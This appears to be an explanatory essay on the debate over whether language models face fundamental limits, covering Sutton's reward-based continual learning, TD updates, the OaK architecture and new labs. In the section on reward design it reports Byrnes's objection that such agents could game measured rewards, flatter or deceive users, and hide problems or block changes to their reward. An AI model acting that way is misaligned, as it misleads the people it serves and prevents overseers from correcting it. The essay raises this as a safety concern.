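# Reward-based continually learning systems and the dispute over whether large language models have reached fundamental limits

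## What would it mean for language models to reach a fundamental limit?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. For years developers improved them mainly by scaling, which means using more computation, more data, and more weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Researchers disagree about whether scaling can lead to general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn and do whatever a person can.

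Richard Sutton is the most prominent doubter. He won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. In 2026 he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start his own, Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sutton objects that language models imitate people, and that they stop learning once their makers release them. He wants agents that learn from reward for as long as they run.

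When headline writers ask whether language models have "hit a wall", they could mean at least four things, and a model could have reached one of these limits while being far from another. Knowing how a model is made and what stops when it is released makes the limits easier to tell apart.

### How developers build a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather text from books, websites and scientific papers and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. An algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Beyond Static Models*, write the quantity that this process pushes down as

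$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the passage, and *P* is the probability the model gave the actual token after reading everything before it. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the sum sharply. The formula compares the model's guess with what some writer wrote next and has no term for truth or usefulness. Sutton's argument relies heavily on the fact that the comparison is with a writer's words.

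According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Given a question, the model may produce more questions instead of an answer, as if it were continuing the list of questions in an exam paper.

Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it instructions paired with good answers and use much the same prediction objective as before. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, these are scored, and the weights shift towards answers that score well. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, which suits mathematics and code. The same report finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this later training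 and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. Anyone who claims that language models cannot do something therefore has to specify whether they mean the pretrained model, which has only learned to imitate text, or the model that companies sell, which has also learned from reward.

The developer then releases the model and freezes its weights. As Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the weights don't change when a user tells the model that it did a good job. This is reasonable, because if a model updated itself on every user's feedback, bad actors could easily turn it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it lose much of its original training.

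Language models are not completely frozen after release, since developers fine-tune them further and connect them to databases of recent facts. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, gives an example that comes closer to learning during use. As far as he understands it, the coding company Cursor collects data from a great many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the weights in one batch. Javed counts this as continual learning, but an inefficient kind, because no single user can teach the model anything specific.

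### Monday's correction

Suppose an office worker uses an AI assistant to prepare invoices. On Monday it writes a date with the month first. She tells it that her firm puts the day first, and the assistant does so for the rest of the conversation. When she opens a new conversation on Tuesday, it puts the month first again.

On Monday the correction went into the context, the text that the model reads while it answers. It changed the model's behaviour because every later token depended on the whole conversation, but it did not change the weights. On Tuesday the context started out empty, leaving only the weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the forgetfulness of in-context learning, meaning that what the model picks up in one call is gone by the next unless someone puts it back into the prompt.

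Many products put this information back with a "memory" feature, which saves a note about the date format in a separate database and pastes it into Tuesday's context. The invoice then comes out right, although the model's weights haven't changed. This is adequate for a date format, but it works less well for things that are hard to write down, such as how to handle a touchy client. The context is also finite, though several companies now offer room for one to two million tokens.

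Whether a language model "learns" from its context is partly a dispute about the word. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that running a transformer block (the building unit of most language models) with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context after a small change to some of its weights. In that sense, the context works like temporary retraining. Javed says that context changes the model's state but not its weights. The two descriptions are compatible, and both imply that the effect ends when the context is removed.

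*Cortex* (2026) proposes measuring the loss by scoring a model on a set of tasks with the relevant context in view, scoring it again without that context, and subtracting the second score from the first. A large difference, or "context gap", indicates a memory failure, because the model can use the information but loses the benefit when the text is removed. If the model does badly both times, the gap is close to zero and the problem is probably its capability. The invoice assistant has a memory failure, since it is capable of writing dates with the day first.

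Simply training the correction into the weights works poorly. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested models that could see only the last 2,000 tokens of a long document. Updating the weights on the whole document recovered none of the accuracy lost by cutting the text. In a separate test with a hundred facts, the model scored 0.80 when the facts were in the prompt and 0.30 when they had been trained into the weights. These results cover particular methods and models, so they don't show that the approach is impossible, but they do show that a few more training steps on recent information are no substitute for having it in the prompt. Training on something new can also destroy earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

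### Learning from reward

In Sutton's alternative, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number indicating how well things are going. For the invoice assistant, the observation might be the client's file and the action a finished invoice, with a reward of 1 if the worker accepts it and 0 if she has to correct it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

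Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact. They define an agent as a function from a history of actions and observations to a set of probabilities for the next action. This is a much wider notion than the commercial "AI agent", a language model that uses software tools on its own; a thermostat would qualify. The designer's problem is to find the agent with the best performance, for instance the highest average reward over time, or the highest discounted sum

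$$R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \ldots$$

where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Agents can cope with such delays by learning to predict the rewards to come, which is the idea behind temporal-difference learning.

A reward measures how good an action was without showing what the right action would have been. In pretraining, the text always supplies the "right" token but never shows whether writing it did anyone any good. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues that a language model in conversation therefore has no standard of correctness, whereas in reinforcement learning the right action is whatever brings reward.

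Many reinforcement learning agents can eventually stop learning, such as one that has mastered Go. Abel and colleagues call a problem *continual* if the best agents for it never stop learning. They start from a set of fixed behaviours, such as every possible setting of a network's weights, and define learning as switching between these behaviours in response to experience. In a continual problem, all the best agents keep switching forever instead of eventually settling on one behaviour. This definition makes "continual" a property of the problem, but leaves open whether an office assistant or a scientist faces such a problem. Sutton and Javed are sure that they do, because they think the world is far too big for any agent to have learned it in advance.

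Chen and colleagues define continual learning more traditionally, as learning a series of tasks, each with its own data, while staying good at the old ones. This requires someone to divide the world into tasks first, which makes it rather unlike ordinary work. The dispute over language models is about a more demanding kind of learning, which happens during use, keeps earlier knowledge and has no separate training phase.

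A well-kept file of notes might pass that test if the test is taken literally, which is why the critics keep emphasising the weights. Sutton argues in the Sequoia interview that pretraining did much more than store facts, because it formed and organised new concepts by changing weights. He sees no reason for that process to happen only once.

### Four claims in one word

A levelling-off in performance and a finite supply of text are separate problems that call for different evidence, but they are easy to confuse. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* moves from signs of levelling off to the supply of text as though they were a single problem.

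One claim is that each further gain costs more than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the computation removes a fifth of a model's prediction error. Three such steps, which take a thousand times the computation, then remove about half of it. Optimists can accept this, since the scaling laws that researchers fit to real models have roughly this shape. The question is whether the gains remain worth the money. It would support the pessimists if performance on useful tasks flattened while spending climbed, and count against them if useful abilities kept arriving on schedule or someone found a cheaper way to get the same result. Prediction error alone can't settle the question, because a small drop in error may be the difference between failing at a task and solving it. A commentary in Fortune (2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in November 2024 that models were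 "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", though what had happened was at most a slowdown.

Running out of training text is a separate limit from diminishing returns, and either could occur without the other. "The internet is finite," Sutton says, and the world is massively bigger than what people have stored on it. One can test this claim by comparing the stock of usable text with what training runs consume, then checking whether models can keep improving with other data. Success with synthetic data would count against the claim, but Javed argues that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. Answering his objection would require a system that improves using data it has gathered and judged for itself.

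A much stronger claim is that the training objective or the architecture has a ceiling that no amount of scale can remove. Today's failures can't establish this, because next year's model may succeed. It needs a proof, or at least a principled argument, whose assumptions hold for real systems. A single counterexample would refute it, but only if the claim covers that kind of system. A model that succeeds after training on rewards, for example, is little evidence of what imitation alone could have achieved. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) is a borderline case. It argues from scaling laws that raising the models' reliability to scientific standards is "intractable by any reasonable measure". Strictly speaking, this is a claim about the resources required, but the requirement is so large that it would act as a ceiling for anyone who could improve reliability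 only through scale.

Finally, language models may lack an ability that scale does not supply. Learning after release is the standard example. In Patel's summary, Sutton holds that models will need a new architecture to learn on the job, however far developers scale them. A test that small and large models fail alike, with no upward trend, would support this claim. The claim would be wrong if larger models gained the ability without anyone having designed it in. If engineers instead added a component that supplied the ability, the critics would have been right about scale, but any who had concluded that language models were a dead end would have been wrong.

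Progress on one limit may therefore not be evidence of progress on another. A model that proves hard theorems is evidence against a general slowdown, but it may still make mistakes in routine work such as processing an invoice. Preventing models from forgetting what they have learned would not increase the supply of human-written text.

### Who holds what

Sutton and Javed make nearly all of the case for a fundamental limit. They argue that human data will hold language models back, that imitation is the wrong objective, and that the models lack continual learning. They still call language models a scientific breakthrough, and Sutton puts the skilled use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". In the Chinese interview *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton counts fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun's company among the new firms that focus on learning from experience. Gary Marcus,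 a long-standing critic of the industry, calls it a fantasy that continued scaling will turn language models into general intelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was describing a missing ability when he told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Transformer reports that Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, expects a major change in algorithms and thinks continual learning is perhaps three to five big papers away. Two people at Anthropic are more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution within 2026.

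Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is harder to classify. He once dismissed worries about continual learning because he thought scaled systems would end up indistinguishable from human learners anyway. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) now expects superhuman engineering within a few years, from models that will not be "dramatically different in nature".

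Patel's own position has changed the most. In June 2025 he called continual learning a huge bottleneck. By November 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours, and Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. These views are compatible because he still thinks the ability is missing but no longer thinks its absence will hold up AI research for long.

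## How does a reward-based continually learning system work?

When Patel asked Sutton about a future agent that learns continually, Sutton objected to the word "future". He replied that agents that learn from experience "exist all the time", because reinforcement learning is learning from experience. Patel had meant an agent with something like a person's range of abilities, which nobody has built, but the basic design exists and is simple enough to work through by hand.

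### The four parts of the agent

Suppose Sutton rebuilt the invoice assistant. In the interview he divides an agent into perception, a policy, a value function and a transition model.

Perception turns the stream of observations into a *state*, the agent's representation of its current situation. The assistant observes emails and spreadsheets, but there may be no explicit mention in them that a client is still cross about last month's bill, so perception has to infer this and keep it in the state. The policy then chooses an action for that state, such as drafting the invoice or asking the worker a question. The value function produces a single number for how much reward the agent can expect from then on.

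The transition model, a kind of world model, predicts what will happen if the agent takes a particular action. It includes knowledge of physics, but Sutton also includes abstract knowledge, such as how to travel from California to Edmonton. The agent can use the model to plan. Before emailing the client, it can predict where several possible emails would lead and check the value of each predicted state.

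A continual learner differs from other systems with these parts in when the parts learn. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which Sutton helped write, has every part learn on every time step, with no special training phase. Even the procedures that decide what the agent should learn about, and how fast, run on every step. This lets the agent learn slowly about things that seem stable and speed up again when they start to change.

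### Temporal-difference learning

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A chess player who learns only from the final result has to divide the credit or blame among perhaps forty moves. Temporal-difference learning instead uses a value function to forecast the result throughout the game. When she captures a piece, her forecast of winning rises, and that rise reinforces the capture.

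Write *V(s)* for the value of state *s*. The agent acts, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s′*. The temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The first two terms make up a new forecast, and the last is the old one. The new forecast is usually better because the agent makes it one step later, when it has seen a little more of what happens. So the agent moves the old forecast part of the way towards it:

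$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

The step size α sets how far.

Suppose the assistant has half-written an invoice and will receive a reward of 1 if the worker accepts it. *V(s)* is 0.5, which represents an even chance of acceptance. The assistant looks up the client's purchase order number, and the resulting state has a value of 0.7. The worker hasn't accepted the invoice yet, so *r* is 0. γ can be 1 because work on an invoice ends, which keeps the total reward finite. The error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With α at 0.1, *V(s)* rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52.

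The same error can train the policy. Because it was positive, the agent becomes slightly more likely to look up the number next time.

Over many invoices, these small corrections carry the reward back to the earliest steps. Suppose every job passes through three states (file open, draft written, invoice submitted), all values start at 0, and the worker always accepts. With the same α and γ, the values develop like this:

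| Invoices completed | File open | Draft written | Invoice submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.271 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

From the first invoice, the agent learns only about the last state. On the second, it raises its value estimate for the draft, because the draft leads to a state that now has value. By the fiftieth, the agent predicts most of the reward as soon as it opens the file. Practical systems often speed this up by keeping a fading record of recently visited states, so that each prediction error updates the value estimates for all of them at once.

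Patel raised a harder case, a startup whose founder may wait ten years for a payout. Sutton thinks the same mechanism covers it. Progress makes the founder believe success is more likely, and that change in belief rewards the steps that produced it. This requires a value function that can recognise progress. A founder who mistakes a flattering press article for progress will reinforce the wrong behaviour, perhaps for years, before actual results correct the forecast.

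This is the weak point of learning from one's own forecasts, since an error in *V(s′)* spreads backwards to *V(s)*. It gets worse when the agent faces too many states to give each its own entry in a table. A neural network then computes the values from its weights *w*, and the update becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_w V(s)$$

The last factor measures how strongly, and in which direction, each weight affects *V(s)*. Changing those weights also changes the values of other states, which helps if a lesson about one client's invoices applies to another's and does harm if it doesn't. In some combinations of methods, the errors compound and the values grow without limit, a danger that Sutton and Andrew Barto discuss at length in their textbook.

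### Most of the learning doesn't come from reward

Whether an invoice is accepted or rejected provides at most one bit of information. A new employee learns far more than that in a morning, and Patel asked whether temporal-difference learning could take in information as quickly. Sutton agreed that reward alone would be too little, but said that "we learn from all the data."

Sutton was referring to the transition model. Before the assistant sends a reminder, this model predicts how the client will respond. It can then learn from any difference between its prediction and the actual reply, even without a reward. For example, it can learn from a rude reply from a client who usually pays within a day. The model also has to predict reward, but Sutton calls that "a small, crucial part" of it.

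A good model also lets the agent learn more from each reward. If the worker starts rejecting invoices without a purchase order number, an agent with no model has to go through many more jobs before the rejections change how it handles the early steps. An agent with a model can run simulated jobs between real ones and apply the same update to those. Sutton published a design like this, called Dyna, around 1990. It works only as well as the model does, because simulated jobs with the wrong consequences train the agent on events that wouldn't happen.

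### A world too big to learn in advance

Javed and Sutton believe the world is too big for an agent to learn everything first and then stop, an idea called the "big world hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, an agent can hold only a rough approximation of the world and has to keep revising it. Sutton gives the example of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning the specifics of the job, such as the clients and their tastes, because nobody could have taught the employee all of that beforehand.

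A bigger network can hold a better approximation, but it doesn't obviously solve the problem, because the world also contains other people, companies and networks that are changing at the same time. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) describe the task as choosing which information to take in, keep and discard. They also argue that the artificial environments researchers use to test continual learners match this task poorly, partly because the environments change in unnatural ways. A method that does well in them may still do badly in a real setting such as an office.

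The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with standard reinforcement learning, which usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. An agent much smaller than its world can't have such a state. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that the aims of continual learning conflict with this formalism, with the search for a single optimal policy, and with judging agents mainly by their expected sum of rewards. Michael Bowling is a long-standing colleague of Sutton's at Alberta, so this criticism comes from inside the programme. The update rule above still works as a rule of thumb in a big world, but the textbook guarantees mostly don't apply.

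The hypothesis is a good reason for a system to keep updating, but a weaker reason to update its weights, since the system could also record a client's tastes in a file of notes.

If each assistant learns from its own office, a company with a thousand assistants will soon have a thousand different agents. Sutton sees this mostly as an opportunity, because a developer could copy an agent that has already learned, so new agents wouldn't have to start from scratch as children do. He expects this to matter more than anything agents learn from people. Merging what the copies have learned is riskier, because knowledge from outside might contain something like a virus or change an agent so much that, in Sutton's words, "you can lose your mind this way."

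### OaK, an agent that sets its own problems

The assistant needs to plan in units larger than single keystrokes, such as "get a reply from the client", and in a big world no designer can list all of these units in advance. Sutton's proposed architecture, OaK (short for options and knowledge), is meant to let the agent create them itself. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, sets out five successive steps.

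1. The agent constructs a *feature*, some aspect of its situation that it can detect. For the assistant, this might be that the client has replied.
2. It sets itself a *subtask* based on the feature, here to reach a state in which the client has replied.
3. It learns an *option* that solves the subtask. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as sending a reminder, waiting two days, then asking the worker to phone, and stopping once a reply arrives.
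4. It learns a *model* of the option, which predicts the result of running the whole thing. Perhaps a reply comes after four days on average, at some cost in goodwill.
5. It *plans* with these models, so that it can string together "get a reply", "settle the disputed line" and "get paid" without considering the individual keystrokes.

The agent can then build new features from what it has learned and repeat the process. It can keep the features that help with planning and replace the rest. The agent doesn't need to be told that replies matter, although the main reward still comes from outside.

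Researchers have had workable methods for learning options and their models since the late 1990s, at least in small problems. The first step, choosing what deserves a subtask, is much less settled. An agent can detect an enormous number of things, nearly all of them useless, and it has to guess which ones to pursue before it has seen the benefit. OaK also requires every component to learn continually without breaking down, which ordinary deep networks struggle to do. In a 2025 keynote on the design, Sutton named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck. OaK is best read as a research plan, since no one has shown the full loop running in anything like an office.

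### Learning from a stream

Most deep reinforcement learning systems keep a large store of past experience and train on random samples from it, often using each item many times. Consecutive observations resemble one another, so a network that trains only on the latest ones tends to overfit to them. Sutton and Javed instead want an agent to use each observation once, as it arrives, and then discard it.

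That would save a great deal of memory and energy. It also means the agent gets only one chance to learn from each event, so it matters a lot which weights it changes and by how much. This is why OaK gives every weight its own step size, which the agent also learns.

The idea goes back to IDBD, an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992. Suppose that the assistant predicts how many days a client will take to pay from a list of inputs *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, each with its own weight. After an error δ, here just the gap between the actual and the predicted number of days, IDBD makes two changes:

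$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i h_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + e^{\beta_i}\,\delta\,x_i$$

The step size for weight *i* is $e^{\beta_i}$, θ is a small constant, and *hᵢ* is a fading record of recent changes to that weight. If the new error pushes the weight in the same direction as its recent changes, the product is positive and the step size grows. If it pushes the other way, the step size shrinks.

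One input might be the size of the invoice and another the last digit of the invoice number. Size predicts late payment, so early errors keep pushing its weight in the same direction and the agent learns that weight quickly. The digit predicts nothing, so errors push its weight up and down at random, and its step size shrinks until the agent has practically stopped learning from it. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, would normally use one step size for both weights, so noise would keep changing the digit's weight.

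Oak Lab's first research post extended this to neural networks under the name NetworkIDBD. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own*, the new algorithm found the real pattern amid the noise in the lab's tests, while gradient descent did not. The result is promising for learning from a noisy stream, but it compares ways of adjusting weights, which is far from demonstrating an agent that can do a job.

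### Where the reward would come from

In April 2025, Sutton and David Silver, a former student of his who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, published the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They divide recent AI into an era of simulation, when agents mastered games, and an era of human data, when language models learned from text. They argue that the next era will bring agents that learn mainly from their own experience. These agents would have a continuous stream of experience that might last for years, whereas a chatbot has a short conversation. They would act on the world directly and plan with models of what their actions cause.

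These systems would also need rewards that don't depend on a person's opinion of each action. Silver and Sutton propose basing these rewards on measurements of the world, such as health data, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. For a user who wanted to get fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. A second network would choose and weight the measurements to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct the network over time.

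Sutton told Patel that the choice of reward is "arbitrary". For a chess player it is winning, for a squirrel it may be getting nuts, and for animals in general it is avoiding pain and pursuing pleasure. He would also add an internal reward for coming to understand the environment better.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent safe. He accepts that these agents could become extremely powerful, and that worries him. The fitness agent is rewarded for the steps a tracker records, so it could earn reward without the user exercising if the tracker were on a dog's collar. Rewarding the user's satisfaction instead gives the agent a reason to flatter, deceive or pressure the user. Silver and Sutton had already argued that people can adjust a bad reward as problems appear. That works while the agent is weak, but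 an agent that plans years ahead may predict that the adjustment will reduce its reward, and so have a reason to hide the problem or prevent the change. Byrnes points out that human kindness seems to depend on innate social drives, which neuroscience can't yet explain well enough for anyone to copy.

His objection concerns safety more than capability, since an agent with a terrible reward might still be very good at getting it. But the problem would also appear in harmless products, where an assistant would earn the same reward for an invoice with a well-hidden mistake as for a correct one. Silver and Sutton need measurements that remain good guides even after an agent has spent years trying to raise them, and listing the available measurements doesn't show that any of them will.

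### What such agents have achieved

Games avoid the difficulty, because the rules define winning. They have also produced reinforcement learning's most famous successes.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself, using temporal-difference learning. Sutton says it beat the world's best players, though it may only have played at about their level. He regards AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as largely a scaled-up version of the same process with a better search. AlphaGo began by studying human games. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) describes how its successor, AlphaZero, taught itself chess from the rules, without human games. Sutton, a chess player, was struck by how patiently AlphaZero would give up pieces for a better position.

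AlphaZero was also stronger than AlphaGo. Removing the human examples made the system better, which is the best evidence in the record for Sutton's view. He takes it as another case of his "bitter lesson", that general methods with lots of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. AlphaZero is weaker evidence for temporal-difference learning in particular. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero used it, but the published system trained its value network on the final results of games, as AlphaGo had.

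MuZero went further in 2019 by learning its own model of each game, so it could plan without using the game's rules in its search. It mastered Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that DeepMind had to train it separately for each game, so the method was general but each trained agent was specialized. Sutton answered that MuZero's makers had not been trying to build one agent for all the games, and that the idea itself is "totally general", since a person who plays both chess and Atari is just moving between situations in one world.

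That explains why MuZero was narrow, but it doesn't show that a broader version would have worked. A good agent must apply what it learns in one state to others, and Sutton said that no methods are good at this. He thinks that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers tinkered until they found a representation that did. His criticism covers all of deep learning, so it applies to the agents he prefers as well as to language models.

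The game-playing systems weren't continual learners either. AlphaZero trained on a store of recent games in a separate phase, then played its matches with fixed weights. It could generate millions of practice games at no risk, in a world small enough to simulate exactly. Silver and Sutton concede in their essay that the agents of that era never moved beyond closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. The games show that learning from reward can surpass human knowledge where practice is easy to generate and success is clear, but they offer little evidence about an agent that has to learn on the job from a few dissatisfied clients.

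### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Two companies are now trying to make that crossing, with quite different ideas of how to do it.

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. Its "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the lab is in Toronto and quotes Sutton as saying that current deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* described the company that month as still in its earliest stages. At its launch, the company had put forward the work on step sizes.

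Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* calls the intended system a "superlearner", which would discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. Sequoia is an investor, so its description is a statement of ambition.

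The same announcement says that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If this means a simulation, it would suit Silver's strengths, because practice would again be easy to generate in large amounts. It would also put him at odds with Sutton and Javed, who say that the real world is far more complex than any simulator. An agent trained in a simulation might have much more to learn in the real world, so it would need to keep learning well when it moved there.

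Ineffable has far more money. It raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Three of the six "cofounders" who joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at a professional level after first learning from recordings of human games. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was also among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, so Ineffable may try to automate the search for the better methods that Sutton says the field lacks. The company confirmed the hires to Kahn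 but declined to say more.

Oak Lab and Ineffable are both young, so a few quiet months from either are weak evidence against its approach. The longer record of reinforcement learning is stronger evidence. Researchers have had about forty years to build a broadly capable agent that doesn't start from human data, though for most of that time they had a tiny fraction of the money now going into language models. As of early December 2026, no such agent has publicly matched language models across a broad range of tasks. Neither company has shown one that can draft a letter, repair a program and explain a tax form, all of which any leading language model can do.

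## Why do some researchers think language models are the wrong starting point?

Sutton thinks language models are a bad foundation, even if they are the most useful systems anyone has built so far. His objection is about what each approach could eventually achieve, and his own agents can't yet do most of what a language model does. He made most of this case to Patel in September 2025, when companies were already training models on rewards as well as text. Some of his arguments apply only to the pretrained network, while others also apply to the finished product.

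### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton holds that understanding the world means being able to predict what will happen, especially as a result of one's own actions. A language model learns to predict what a person would say. He concludes that it has no model of the world and only imitates people, who do have one.

Patel objected that a model will predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but he doesn't count the answer as a real prediction because the model won't be surprised or change if the user says something else. Patel suggested that next-token prediction already works like this, since the network guesses the next token and then adjusts. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action, whereas a world model predicts what the world does in response.

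That reply applies better to a chatbot than to pretraining, where the network takes no actions. It predicts every token in a document, and many documents record what happened next. In a computer log, the machine's output follows a command, so a network that predicts the output well must have learned something about what commands do.

A language model learning from text can't choose which actions to try, and this is a real handicap. Hospital records may show that patients on the strongest drugs die most often, because doctors give those drugs to the sickest people. Someone who only reads the records could conclude that the drugs are killing patients, a mistake that a trial would reveal. But text often explains such patterns, which is partly why language models have learned so much about cause and effect without running experiments.

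In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel complained that this use of "world model" defines the term by how a system was built and ignores what it can do. But Sutton does have an ability in mind, that of noticing a failed prediction and learning from it. Language models can do this within a conversation, for instance by abandoning an approach to a maths problem that isn't working, but they lose what they learned when the conversation ends, even if they have been trained with rewards.

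### A system without a goal

Sutton's second argument is about goals. It has four steps:

1. Knowledge has to be capable of being right or wrong, so a learner needs a standard to check it against.
2. A goal supplies the standard, because the right action is the one that brings the most reward.
3. A language model has no goal. Predicting tokens doesn't count, because it doesn't influence anything in the world.
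4. A language model therefore can't tell in use whether it said the right thing, and can't learn from use. Its pretraining doesn't even give it prior knowledge, since a prior is a first guess about some truth.

Step 3 holds only for pretrained models. A model trained to solve maths problems has a right answer to aim for, and Sutton conceded to Patel that such a model is "in some way given that goal to find the proof." He thinks maths is a special case because its rules are known in advance, while an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. But rewards can also come from outside maths, and if a worker's acceptance of an invoice can be used to train Sutton's agent, it can also be used to train a language model.

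Step 4 also looks weaker once there is a reward. Patel argues that learning from reward would never begin without the starting point that imitation provides. If an answer takes 100 tokens and each can be any of 50,000, a network with random weights has about one chance in 10⁴⁷⁰ of writing a particular answer. Even if a great many answers were acceptable, it would practically never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can start improving immediately. Sutton himself says that people can supply prior knowledge to a reinforcement learning agent because reward provides a way to check it, and pretraining meets that standard.

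Patel goes too far when he adds that imitation is simply reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. In reinforcement learning, an agent's action affects what it sees next, but in pretraining the next token comes from the document regardless of what the network predicted.

Sutton is still right that today's products mostly don't learn from use, and training them with rewards before release doesn't change that. But a system can keep learning as a whole even if the network at its centre is frozen. A company could save a worker's corrections, add them to the assistant's notes, and train the next version on them. That system would learn, though perhaps too slowly or too generally to satisfy the worker.

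### The bitter lesson

In his best-known argument, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat the alternatives by a large margin, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have today's computers, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Then much more computation becomes available, and a general method overtakes their systems. Sutton gives the example of computer chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This dismayed researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game.

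Many people read the essay as an argument for scaling language models, which can use enormous amounts of computation. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the models are both a positive and a negative example. They showed what scale could do, but they also depend on human knowledge, which he expects to hold them back until systems that learn from experience overtake them. Patel, trying to put Sutton's case as strongly as he could, added that most of a language model's computation goes to running it for users. The model learns nothing from that use, which is wasteful for a method that is supposed to exploit computation.

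Even if learning from experience eventually proves more effective, starting with human data may not be a mistake. AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman. Patel borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step between the water wheels of 1800 and solar panels.

Sutton accepts that nothing in principle prevents a system from starting with human knowledge and then learning from experience. His objection is that in practice this has always turned out badly, and he speculates that researchers become psychologically attached to the human knowledge. Javed makes a commercial version of this argument, saying that new methods will probably perform worse before they perform better, and that large companies with products to sell can't accept that. Both explanations are about people and companies, so they are weak evidence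 of a limit in the networks themselves. Sutton also told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and may not hold for the next.

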